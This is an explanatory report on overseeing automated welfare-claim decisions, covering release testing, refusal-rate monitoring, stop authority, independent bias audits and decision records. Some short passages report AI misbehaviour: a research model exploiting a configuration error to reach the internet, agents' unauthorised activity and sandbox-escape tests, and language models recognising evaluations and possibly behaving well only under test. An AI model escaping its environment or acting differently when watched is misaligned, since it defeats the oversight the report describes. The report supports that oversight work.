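Both models refuse 10% of claims, so the overall rate doesn't show that 40 claimants would get a different result. At ten minutes each, officials can read those 40 files in under seven hours. Suppose the new model corrects seven of the old model's ten wrong refusals but wrongly refuses six people whom the old model would have paid. Wrong refusals would fall from ten to nine, and the new model would do better on a test of overall accuracy. But over a full year of 10,000 claims, it would wrongly refuse about 30 people whom the old model would have paid. If all six files in the sample come from customers of one payroll firm, the provider probably has a fault it can fix before release.

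Fixed test sets have two weaknesses. Programmers who see the results repeatedly may adjust the model until it does well on those particular claims, which is one reason to have outsiders test it on other claims. A set of old claims may also contain no example of a new situation, just as none of CrowdStrike's 12 test cases required a value in the 21st field.

Releasing a new model to a small share of claims helps less in a small office than in a company with millions of machines. If the new version decides 5% of claims, it handles 10 a week and would normally refuse one. If it refuses 20% of claims, twice the normal rate, the office would expect 8 refusals among 40 claims after four weeks instead of 4. An alarm set three standard deviations above the normal count would require 10 refusals, and the chance of reaching that number would be only about one in four. During the trial, two people with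 identical claims could also get different decisions in the same week.

The office can avoid both problems by first running the new model in the background on all 200 weekly claims while the old model still decides them. A doubled refusal rate would then probably be obvious within a week, and nobody would lose money because of it. A small live release is still useful afterwards, because a background run does not test whether the right letters and payments go out.

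### When AI writes most of the code

The ordinary code around the model counts payslips, applies the threshold and sends letters, and reviewers can still read it. But at some companies, AI tools now write such code faster than people can review it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the shared code. In records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

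Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If these shares and the growth in volume cover roughly the same months, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

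The company's figures did not show the expected rise in faults. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures do not capture undetected defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. They could easily miss an error that makes a system refuse the wrong person, because programmers don't undo changes that seem to work. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

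*When AI builds itself* reports a similar shift at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where Claude's share of merged code rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website. This is a real gain, because those bugs had escaped every check in place at the time, but the reviewer would have missed the rest, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure.

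When one copy of a model writes code and another reviews it, separation of duties may not provide an independent check, because both copies may share a mistaken assumption, as CrowdStrike's definition file and checking program did. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The benefits office could let automated review alone approve a new page layout, but require a person to read any change to the payslip count or the threshold.

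### Watching the refusal rate

Staff can monitor a model's decisions without understanding how it reaches them. The simplest measure is the number of refusals each week, which varies by chance even when nothing is wrong. If each of 200 claims has a 10% chance of refusal, independently of the others, the office expects 20 refusals a week, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 4.24.

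A common control limit, the level that triggers an alarm, is three standard deviations above the mean:

20 + 3 × 4.24 ≈ 32.7 refusals, or about 16.4% of claims.

The alarm therefore goes off at 33 refusals. Chance alone would produce a count that high in about 0.3% of weeks, or once in seven years. The lower limit is 7 refusals, and a count that low also needs investigation, since the system may be making payments to people who do not qualify.

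An alarm can go off even when the model's decisions are correct. If a large local employer closes, many people with incomplete papers may apply at once, and the model may be right to refuse them. Such a change in the incoming claims, or a change in how the data relates to the right decision, is called drift. Drift can make a model less accurate even if nobody has altered it.

A small increase can continue for a long time without triggering the alarm. If the true refusal rate rose to 13%, the office would refuse 26 people in an average week, and the count would reach 33 in only about 9% of weeks. The alarm would take about 11 weeks on average to trigger, and by then the office would have refused about 65 extra people. Adding up each week's excess over 20 usually reveals a lasting increase sooner.

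Monitoring only the total can also miss changes in small groups. Suppose 20 of the weekly claims come from people paid by one payroll firm, and the office normally refuses two of them. If a change in the firm's payslip format raises this to six, the office's total rises only from 20 to 24, far below the limit. A separate limit for this group would not help much, because three standard deviations above a mean of two is just over six, so the alarm would not go off until the seventh refusal.

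Some errors don't change the refusal rate. For example, the model might wrongly refuse five more people a week and wrongly pay five others. And if one refusal in twenty was wrong from the start, that error is already part of the normal rate. To find such errors, officials have to compare decisions with the claim files and the benefit rules. Checking all 20 weekly refusals takes about three hours and twenty minutes. Wrong payments are harder to find among 180 approvals, and the people who receive them are unlikely to complain, so the office also needs to check a random sample of approvals.

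### Stopping the system

An alarm helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the faulty system and that its engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The engineers looked for the cause while the system kept sending orders. Stop authority means that a named person can halt the system without first finding the cause or getting a director's permission.

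OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for training and testing its most capable models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring software passes likely violations of critical security limits to the responsible teams, which OpenAI expects to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At Knight, by contrast, the system kept running while staff were in doubt. The benefits office has more time because its decisions take effect through letters. It could let the duty manager hold all refusal letters until someone has explained the alarm.

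People are reluctant to stop a system if nothing can replace it. If the benefits office stopped the model completely, officials would have to decide 200 claims a week, which would take about 33 hours. They have only 17 spare hours a week, enough for about 100 claims, so a two-week stop would leave about 200 people waiting. If the office held only the model's refusals, approvals could continue, and even in a week with 33 refusals, officials could decide those claims by hand in five and a half hours. This partial stop is enough if the model is refusing too many people, but not if it is also approving the wrong ones. The office needs to keep some officials who can still decide claims, since it cannot train new ones during an incident.

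In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The pause followed a July security incident involving its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, and early evidence that a coming model might have critical hacking capabilities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI described the new safeguards as very costly.

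In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, the company had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. But OpenAI itself decided when its systems were safe enough to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified the company's fixes for them.

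### Reporting incidents

An incident report sets out what went wrong, whom it affected and which controls failed to catch it. In October 2011, ten months before Knight's collapse, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC later criticised the firm for preventing only the exact problem that had occurred.

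A regulator's findings cannot replace a post-mortem, the review that engineers write after a failure to explain how it happened. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a blog post by a web operations engineer, objects to reading the SEC's order as one. The order establishes which rule Knight broke and identifies a second check of the installation as a step that could have averted the loss. That is plausible, but the loss also depended on the undeleted function, the reused marker, the misplaced counter and the lack of a way to stop the software. A firm that added only the second check would still have been unprotected against other faults in the same software.

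Reports also have to reach people outside the organisation. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. In the benefits case, other offices may use the same model, so the provider should warn them when one office finds a fault. The office that found the fault should also reopen the claims that the faulty version refused, without waiting for anyone to appeal. If that version ran for three weeks, it decided about 600 claims and refused 60 or more. The office can find those refusals if it stored the model version with each decision.

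## Testing by people who did not build the system

The benefits office and its provider carry out most of the checks described so far, and both want the system to stay in use. Their tests may also repeat their own misunderstandings of the benefit rules. An independent test, or audit, is done by someone who had no part in building the system and loses nothing if it fails. The tester compares the system's decisions with the ones it should have made.

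### Settling the terms

The terms that the parties agree on before an audit starts largely determine what it can find. Paying the tester does little harm by itself. The risk grows when the client who pays also chooses the tester, reads the report first and decides whether anyone else will see it, because a tester who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

A tester's access can range from seeing only the scores for claims they submit to examining the model's fitted parameters, the training data and the provider's documents, and interviewing staff. The tester also needs authority behind the findings. If the report goes only to the director who bought the system, she can ignore it. The office could instead agree in advance that the system will not go live until an official outside the programme has accepted the report.

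The parties must also decide which claims to test, and how many. Suppose the tester reads 100 randomly chosen refusals and finds no mistakes. The true share of wrong refusals could still be 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no mistakes about one time in twenty. The office's impact assessment sets a limit of 2%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below that limit, the tester would need to read about 150 refusals, more than seven weeks' worth, and find no mistakes.

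### What outputs alone cannot reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers who see only a system's outputs miss too much. They can prove that a fault exists by finding an example, but can rarely show that there is none. Suppose the benefits model wrongly refuses everyone with a certain payslip format and a recent change of address, and that one claim in 2,000 has this combination. If a tester submits 1,000 random claims, there is about a 61% chance that none of them has it, although the fault would affect about five people a year.

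With the model's parameters, the tester could calculate how small changes in each input affect the score and search directly for claims that cross the threshold unexpectedly. With the training data, she might notice that it contained no payslips in the new format. Staff might tell her that officials already distrust the scores for people who have just moved. This information would help her choose what to test, though it would not make an opaque model understandable.

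Access to outputs alone also does little to help repair a fault. A wrong refusal may come from the program that reads payslips, the model or the threshold, and a tester who sees only the final decision cannot examine these parts separately. Providers object that fuller access could expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that testers can work under technical, physical and legal safeguards, for example on the provider's premises and under a confidentiality agreement.

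Careful queries can still reveal more than overall refusal rates do. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes an audit that scores each case twice. The auditor lists the inputs that reveal or stand in for a protected characteristic, such as age, changes them to the advantaged group's values, and resubmits the case with the rest unchanged. If a refused claim's score falls from 74 points to 66, those inputs decided the refusal. Auditing all 10,000 yearly claims would take 20,000 queries.

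In a test on American census data, where the decision was whether someone earned more than $50,000, a reviewer who read the 5% of cases that the method ranked highest would have found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% for a reviewer guided only by group membership. The comparison favors the method because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose result changes under the same substitution that produces the ranking. The audit also misses any stand-in that the auditor did not think to list. After Barach corrected the flagged decisions, a gap between the groups remained because inputs he had classed as merit were correlated with group membership.

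### A test on 1,000 claims

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 decided claims from two groups of claimants, A and B.

| Group | Claims | Refusals | Refusal rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 64 | 8% | 92% |
| B | 200 | 36 | 18% | 82% |

American agencies that enforce employment law often start with the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's rate of favourable results as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 82/92, or 0.89, so the model passes. But the office refuses members of group B 2.25 times as often as members of group A.

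Both figures are correct. The first looks mild because most people in both groups get their money, and a ratio of two large percentages changes slowly. The office could refuse 52 of the 200 people in group B, more than three times group A's rate, and the model would still pass. The rule is usually applied to hiring, where the favourable result is often rare. If an employer hired 8% of one group and 18% of another, the ratio would be 0.44 and the employer would clearly fail.

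The rule is not the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The commission withdrew its AI guidance in 2025, but *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (Legal 500, 2026) notes that the underlying discrimination laws still apply to automated decisions.

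Chance could also produce a gap between two groups. The standard error of the difference in refusal rates is

√(0.08 × 0.92/800 + 0.18 × 0.82/200) ≈ 0.029,

so the gap of 0.10 is about 3.5 standard errors wide. If the office really refused both groups at the same rate, a gap that large would appear less than once in a thousand such tests. With the same rates in a tenth of the sample, 80 claims from group A and 20 from group B, the standard error rises to 0.091 and the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. Chance would produce one that large about a quarter of the time. An office that wanted a reassuring report could therefore get one by ordering a small test.

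### Equal error rates or equal meaning

The gap does not show that the model is wrong, because more people in group B may have savings above the legal limit. To find out, officials have to read the files and establish who was entitled to the benefit. The auditor then has to choose between two reasonable ideas of fairness.

One requirement is that the model should make mistakes at the same rate in both groups. The other is that a refusal should be equally likely to be right in both groups. Suppose the auditor now has 1,000 claims from each group, that 5% of group A's claims and 20% of group B's should be refused, and that the model's error rates are the same for both groups.

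| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Not entitled | 50 | 200 |
| Correctly refused (80% of those not entitled) | 40 | 160 |
| Entitled | 950 | 800 |
| Wrongly refused (2% of those entitled) | 19 | 16 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 32% | 9% |

An official should doubt a refusal in group A much more than one in group B. The provider could make refusals equally reliable in both groups by adjusting the model until it wrongly refused only 4 people in group A. Then 4 of 44 refusals in group A and 16 of 176 in group B would be wrong, about 9% in each. But an entitled person in group B would be nearly five times as likely to lose her money as an entitled person in group A.

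Better engineering would not usually remove this conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is not entitled (its base rate), *t* the share of those people whom the model refuses, and *f* the share of entitled people whom it refuses. Then

wrong refusals / right refusals = (*f*/*t*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If *f* and *t* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the right-hand side differs too, unless *f* is zero and the model never refuses an entitled person. Chouldechova (2017) derived a relation of this kind for yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores, which holds except when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

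The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica journalists objected that it rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk more often than white defendants who did not reoffend. The company that sold it replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. In the version of the data that Barach used, the recorded reoffending rates were 52.3% for black defendants and 39.1% for white defendants, so an imperfect tool could hardly have met both standards.

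Choosing between these measures is a policy decision, and the office should make it before anyone sees the results. For a benefit that pays the rent, the share of entitled people refused is probably the better main measure, because those are the people the system harms. The base rates also need checking. If officials have investigated group B more closely for years, they will have recorded more ineligible people in it, whatever the true rate.

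### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran unusually thorough tests of a welfare model, Smart Check, before deciding whether to adopt it. The model picked out applications for caseworkers to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a learned model that adds up contributions from its inputs, so staff could see which inputs had raised a score. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and left out nationality, gender and obvious stand-ins such as postcodes.

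Even with these left out, the first version of the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others in the city's tests. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training, which reduced the gap on historical data. But in a trial on live applications, the new version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city ended the project.

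Smart Check's developers could inspect how the model worked and were looking for bias, but they could not predict from its workings how it would treat new applicants. They found out by counting its mistakes, which they could have done just as well with an opaque model. The live trial mattered because the developers had tuned their correction for bias to past cases, and the people who applied during the trial differed from those the city had investigated before. The result also reached officials who were willing to abandon a system they had paid for.

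### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial decision software. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor review it every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

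The auditor reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. For tools that select candidates, this is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For tools that score candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

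The median is a poor cutoff for a bias test if the employer rejects people at some other score. In the benefits example, half of each group might score on the favourable side of the median, giving a perfect ratio of 1, even though the office refused 8% of one group and 18% of the other at its threshold of 70.

Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and found published audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule people. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets any of these conditions, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one.

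Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months collecting existing audits, and found 116 in 44 reports. These audits cover about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old figures disappeared.

At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of these audits, while 96% of the individual ratios in Wright and colleagues' smaller collection were above 0.8. These findings are compatible because one audit may contain a dozen ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53%.

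Missing data makes even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some candidates, and the auditor left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios by assigning all the missing people to one group. If the office had another 50 claims, beyond the 1,000, from people whose group was unknown, and all 50 belonged to group B, that group's approval rate would be between 164/250 and 214/250, and the ratio between 0.71 and 0.93. In the New York audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption, and 28% under the milder assumption that the missing people resembled the known ones.

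Auditors may combine data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. One audit used scores from a random-number function, so it could not show how the tool treats people.

The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, published a review of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

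Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential problems included doubts about auditors' independence. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Citing limited resources, it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about or to find out why complaints were so rare. One likely reason is that candidates do not know a tool has scored them, because few employers post the notice.

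The department may now do more. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Employers risk penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day for missing audits and notices, but not for a low ratio.

### Peer reviewers, bank validators and state laws

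Canada's peer review and model validation at American banks cover more of a system than New York's audits do, but they leave more control with the organisation being examined.

| | New York City | Canadian peer review | American banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The employer | The department that wants the system | The bank |
| What the tester sees | Results by sex and race, sometimes from other employers | Documents and, where possible, the model | The bank's own models; a vendor may withhold code and data |
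| What the tester checks | Selection or scoring rates | Impact score, data, fairness, privacy, security and governance | Design, assumptions, and outputs against real outcomes |
| Who acts on a bad result | Nobody has to | The senior official in charge of the programme | People in the bank with enough standing to force a change |
| What the public sees | A summary on a website | The report or a plain-language summary, before launch | Nothing by default |

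The Government of Canada's guide requires review by at least one outside expert for most systems, and at least two independent reports for those with the highest impact level. It treats a reviewer's fee as a potential conflict of interest and suggests paying the reviewer's institution where possible. It advises against two departments reviewing each other, since each would have a reason to be lenient. The reviewer first checks the department's impact score, and the department must resolve any discrepancy before the review continues. Reviewers do not have to reproduce the system's outputs, and one who reads only the department's test report may not notice if the department tested the wrong claims. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason.

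In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for "effective challenge", meaning that informed and objective people criticise a model and can get it changed. The Federal Reserve said this depended on incentives, competence and influence. On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge but states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises it. SR 11-7 had gone into detail on separate reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

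The change is defensible, since a separate department can do careless work and a small bank may not be able to afford one. But examiners can check from an organisation chart whether a validator reports to the developer's boss, while they can judge the rigour of a review only by redoing part of it. The new guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act on unsafe practices that result. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of both.

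For an opaque scoring model, SR 26-2 allows validators to compare the model with other models when they cannot assess its theory, and to compare its outputs with later outcomes. Lenders can make only part of the second comparison, because they see whether the people they accepted repaid but never learn whether those they rejected would have. The benefits office can check its refusals too, because an official can determine from the file whether a refused claimant was entitled.

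Illinois and California expose employers to legal risk for the results of their automated systems without prescribing a particular audit. Since 1 January 2026, an Illinois employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The employer also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group, and must tell employees when it uses AI for these decisions. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case, including how good and recent the tests were and what the employer did about the results.

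A New York employer can satisfy the audit law by publishing the required ratio on time, even if the ratio is bad. The same ratio could help a claimant win in Illinois or California, but someone has to bring the case, and a rejected applicant seldom has figures for anyone but herself. New York's published ratios could supply figures for other applicants if they described the employer's own decisions.

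### How audits fail

An audit can be accurate and still cover too little. The audits required by Local Law 144 leave out age and disability, and they test a single tool even though candidates may pass through several tools and a human interview. In the benefits office, an audit of the model alone would miss applicants who never receive a score because the online form times out on their slow connections. The office can reduce this risk by auditing the whole process, from the first click to the payment or refusal letter.

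Dependence on the client is harder to detect, because a lenient audit looks much like a rigorous one. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether each tool had "passed" its standards, even where demographic data was missing for most applicants. None of its published audits recorded a failure. The tools may all have been sound, or clients with bad results may not have published them.

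The best evidence on how to reduce this dependence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. A regulator could use the same arrangement for decision systems by collecting a fee from every deployer and assigning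 the auditors itself.

A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The benefits model is a fixed formula and cannot detect a test, but the software around it could send claims from the auditor's account to a different version of the model, by design or by mistake.

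Language models can sometimes recognise a test without any such software. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that that year's leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, but less well than people could. A model that recognises a test could answer carefully during it and carelessly afterwards.

The auditor can do the equivalent of the road test by picking past claims without notice, rerunning them on the model she was given and comparing the results with the office's decisions. If the model in use differed on one claim in 100, a sample of 300 would reveal at least one mismatch about 95% of the time. With cryptographic proofs, the office can allow a similar check without handing over the model. A mismatch is weaker evidence with a language model, because many include a random element and may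 answer the same question differently each time. The auditor then has to run each claim several times and compare how often the model refuses it. In either case, she can rerun a claim only if the office stored the data exactly as the model received it.

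## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

An auditor rerunning a claim or a tribunal hearing an appeal depends on what the office stored when it made the decision. Most of what belongs in a decision record is unrelated to the model's internal workings, so an office can keep a thorough record even for an opaque system.

### One refused claim

Suppose a claimant sends the benefits office six payslips, two on paper and four electronic, while the software still counts electronic payslips as missing. A neural network with 100 inputs gives her claim 74 points, and the office refuses it. For each field in the record, the last column of the table below gives a question that nobody could reliably answer later if the office left that field out.

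| Field | Entry | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Received 2 March, scored 9 March at 10:14, letter sent 10 March | Which rules applied, and did she appeal in time? |
| Input as received | Claim form, two scanned payslips, four electronic ones | Did she send what the office says is missing? |
| Input to the model | 100 values, including 4 missing payslips and 3 address changes | Did the software misread her documents? |
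| Data sources | Payslip count from the document reader, address changes from the residents' register | Who has to correct a wrong value? |
| Versions | Model 3.2, data preparation 5.1, January edition of the benefit rules | Did a faulty version decide this claim, and which others did it decide? |
| Score and threshold | 74, refuse at 70 | Did the office use the same threshold for everyone? |
| Random seed | None, because the model has no random element | Should a rerun give exactly the same result? |
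| What the official saw | The score and a one-page summary, but no payslips | Could she have noticed the mistake? |
| What the official did | Opened the claim at 10:20 and confirmed the refusal 40 seconds later | Did a person really decide? |
| Reasons given | "Income not proved: four payslips missing" | Does the benefit rule support the refusal on the grounds the office gave? |
| Route of challenge | Review by another official within 30 days, then the tribunal | Did the office tell her how to object? |

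An appeal officer can find the error by comparing the second and third rows, without knowing how the network arrived at 74. Six payslips arrived, but the software recorded four as missing in the model's input. If the office had stored only the input values, its record would have falsely shown that the woman sent two payslips.

The entries about the official come from the software's log rather than the staff manual. The manual might require her to read every document, but Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from written procedure.

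The office also has to record its reasons when it makes the decision. American courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a 2020 Supreme Court ruling that an agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. Reasons that an official writes a month later may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell whether the official came up with them afterward to justify the decision.

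### Replaying a decision without explaining it

To replay a decision, someone runs the stored model again on the stored inputs. If the score is 74 again, the office probably used the version it named and did not invent the score. The appeal officer can then correct the payslip count and rerun the model. If the score falls to 41, the counting error changed the outcome. If it falls only to 72, the claim would still have failed at the threshold, and she has to look for other errors.

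The officer could replay the network and get 74 every time, yet still be unable to explain in ordinary terms what the score means. Conversely, an official who refuses a claim after an interview may explain her decision well, but nobody can repeat the interview under the same conditions.

Replay fails if the data has changed since the decision. Suppose the office stored only a link to the residents' register, not the value it received. If the claimant moves again in May, a rerun in June will count four address changes instead of three. The office therefore has to record the value itself and the time it was obtained.

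The provider of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, may retire a version even if the office has fixed which version it uses. The office can require by contract that the provider keep retired versions or deposit copies with a third party. Otherwise the office can store the output, but nobody can check which version produced it.

Even an unchanged model may give slightly different results on different hardware, because computers round numbers as they calculate and two chips may add the same numbers in a different order. The difference affects the decision only if the score is close to the cutoff. If the system refuses applicants who score 70 or more, for example, a score of 69.99999 might become 70 and turn an approval into a refusal.

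If a language model chooses its output partly at random, the record should also include the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. The same seed gives the same choices if everything else is identical. The office often cannot ensure identical conditions with a hosted model, so it should store the whole output. If a claim is refused in only 80% of repeated runs, the claimant can use that as evidence that her result depended partly on chance.

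### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent makes a series of choices, and its final answer may rest on an early mistake. Suppose the benefits office used an agent that read the file, searched a tax database, e-mailed the employer and then drafted a decision. If it searched the database with the wrong date of birth, the later steps could look consistent but concern another person.

For each step, the office needs to log the model version, the instructions and text given to the model, the tool the agent used, the exact request it sent, the reply and the time. The log should also contain the agent's permissions, any approval by an official and any change the agent made outside its own workspace. The replies matter most for replaying a decision, because an investigator has to feed the stored replies back to the model instead of contacting the employer again. The employer might answer the same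 question differently, and she should not send a second e-mail just to test the first.

At 30 steps a claim, the office would store 6,000 entries a week instead of 200. The office should not let the agent write the only record. Zhao and colleagues, whose work Brandes draws on, proved that a record written only by the party under audit cannot establish that nothing is missing. Tamper-evident storage reveals later changes, but it does not reveal that an entry was never made. The tax database and the mail server keep their own logs, which an investigator can compare with the agent's.

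### What a record has to answer

Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if its records allow others to assess both single decisions and the whole process, from the first plan for the system to later investigations. They want records to be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the people who will examine them, and they do not want organisations to store everything. Their approach helps an office decide where it needs records, but they leave the format to later work.

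Brandes proposes a format for recording decisions on matters that were open to doubt. He calls such a record sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. If the decision cannot be worked out again, the record must include the reason. He derives ten questions from these four uses.

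Brandes also applied the questions to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content and to send a version of those reasons to a public database. The table gives possible answers for the refused claim, then his grades for the database's form and for 25 real statements from 25 platforms.

| Question, shortened | The refused claim | Does the EU form cover it? | Full answers in 25 statements |
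|---|---|---|---|
| Who asserted what? | The claimant, that she qualifies | Partly | 7 |
| Why was the matter open? | Her form lists six payslips, the software counted two | No | 0 |
| On what material did someone decide? | The form, the payslips and the residents' register | Yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | An official, using the model's score | Yes | 25 |
| Under which rule, and how applied? | The rule on proof of income, applied to the payslip count | Yes | 7 |
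| What was the result, and how far does it reach? | Refusal of this claim only; she may apply again | Yes | 25 |
| What does the result not establish? | That she gave false information | Partly | 0 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Four payslips are still missing | No | 1 |
| Can someone work it out again? | The score, yes; the official's judgement, no | No | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Wrong facts or wrong rule, by review and then tribunal | No | 0 |

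The second question would have been especially useful in the benefits case, because answering it would have required the official to notice that the form and the software did not match.

In 18 of the 25 statements, the platform did not explain in its own words why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. Under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted while grading, the number was 24. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", as the facts it relied on. The zero for the last question is weaker evidence against the platforms. The law requires them to tell the affected user how to seek redress, but the public database has no field for this, and Brandes did not examine the notices users received.

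In a separate test, Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records and put one defect in each copy. The format's existing software check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, which had an empty answer, lacked a field that their subject area required, or contained entries that contradicted each other. Three further checks caught all 113, but this was bound to happen because Brandes had designed both the checks and the defects.

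His two counterexamples are stronger evidence, because one case is enough to show that a check can fail. In the first, he changed a dissenting vote to agreement, and the false record passed every check. In the second, the record was true but the decision misapplied its own rule. That record also passed, although a careful reader could find the error by applying the rule to the listed evidence. The benefits office can therefore let software reject incomplete records, but people need to read a sample and compare it with logs that the deciding official did not write.

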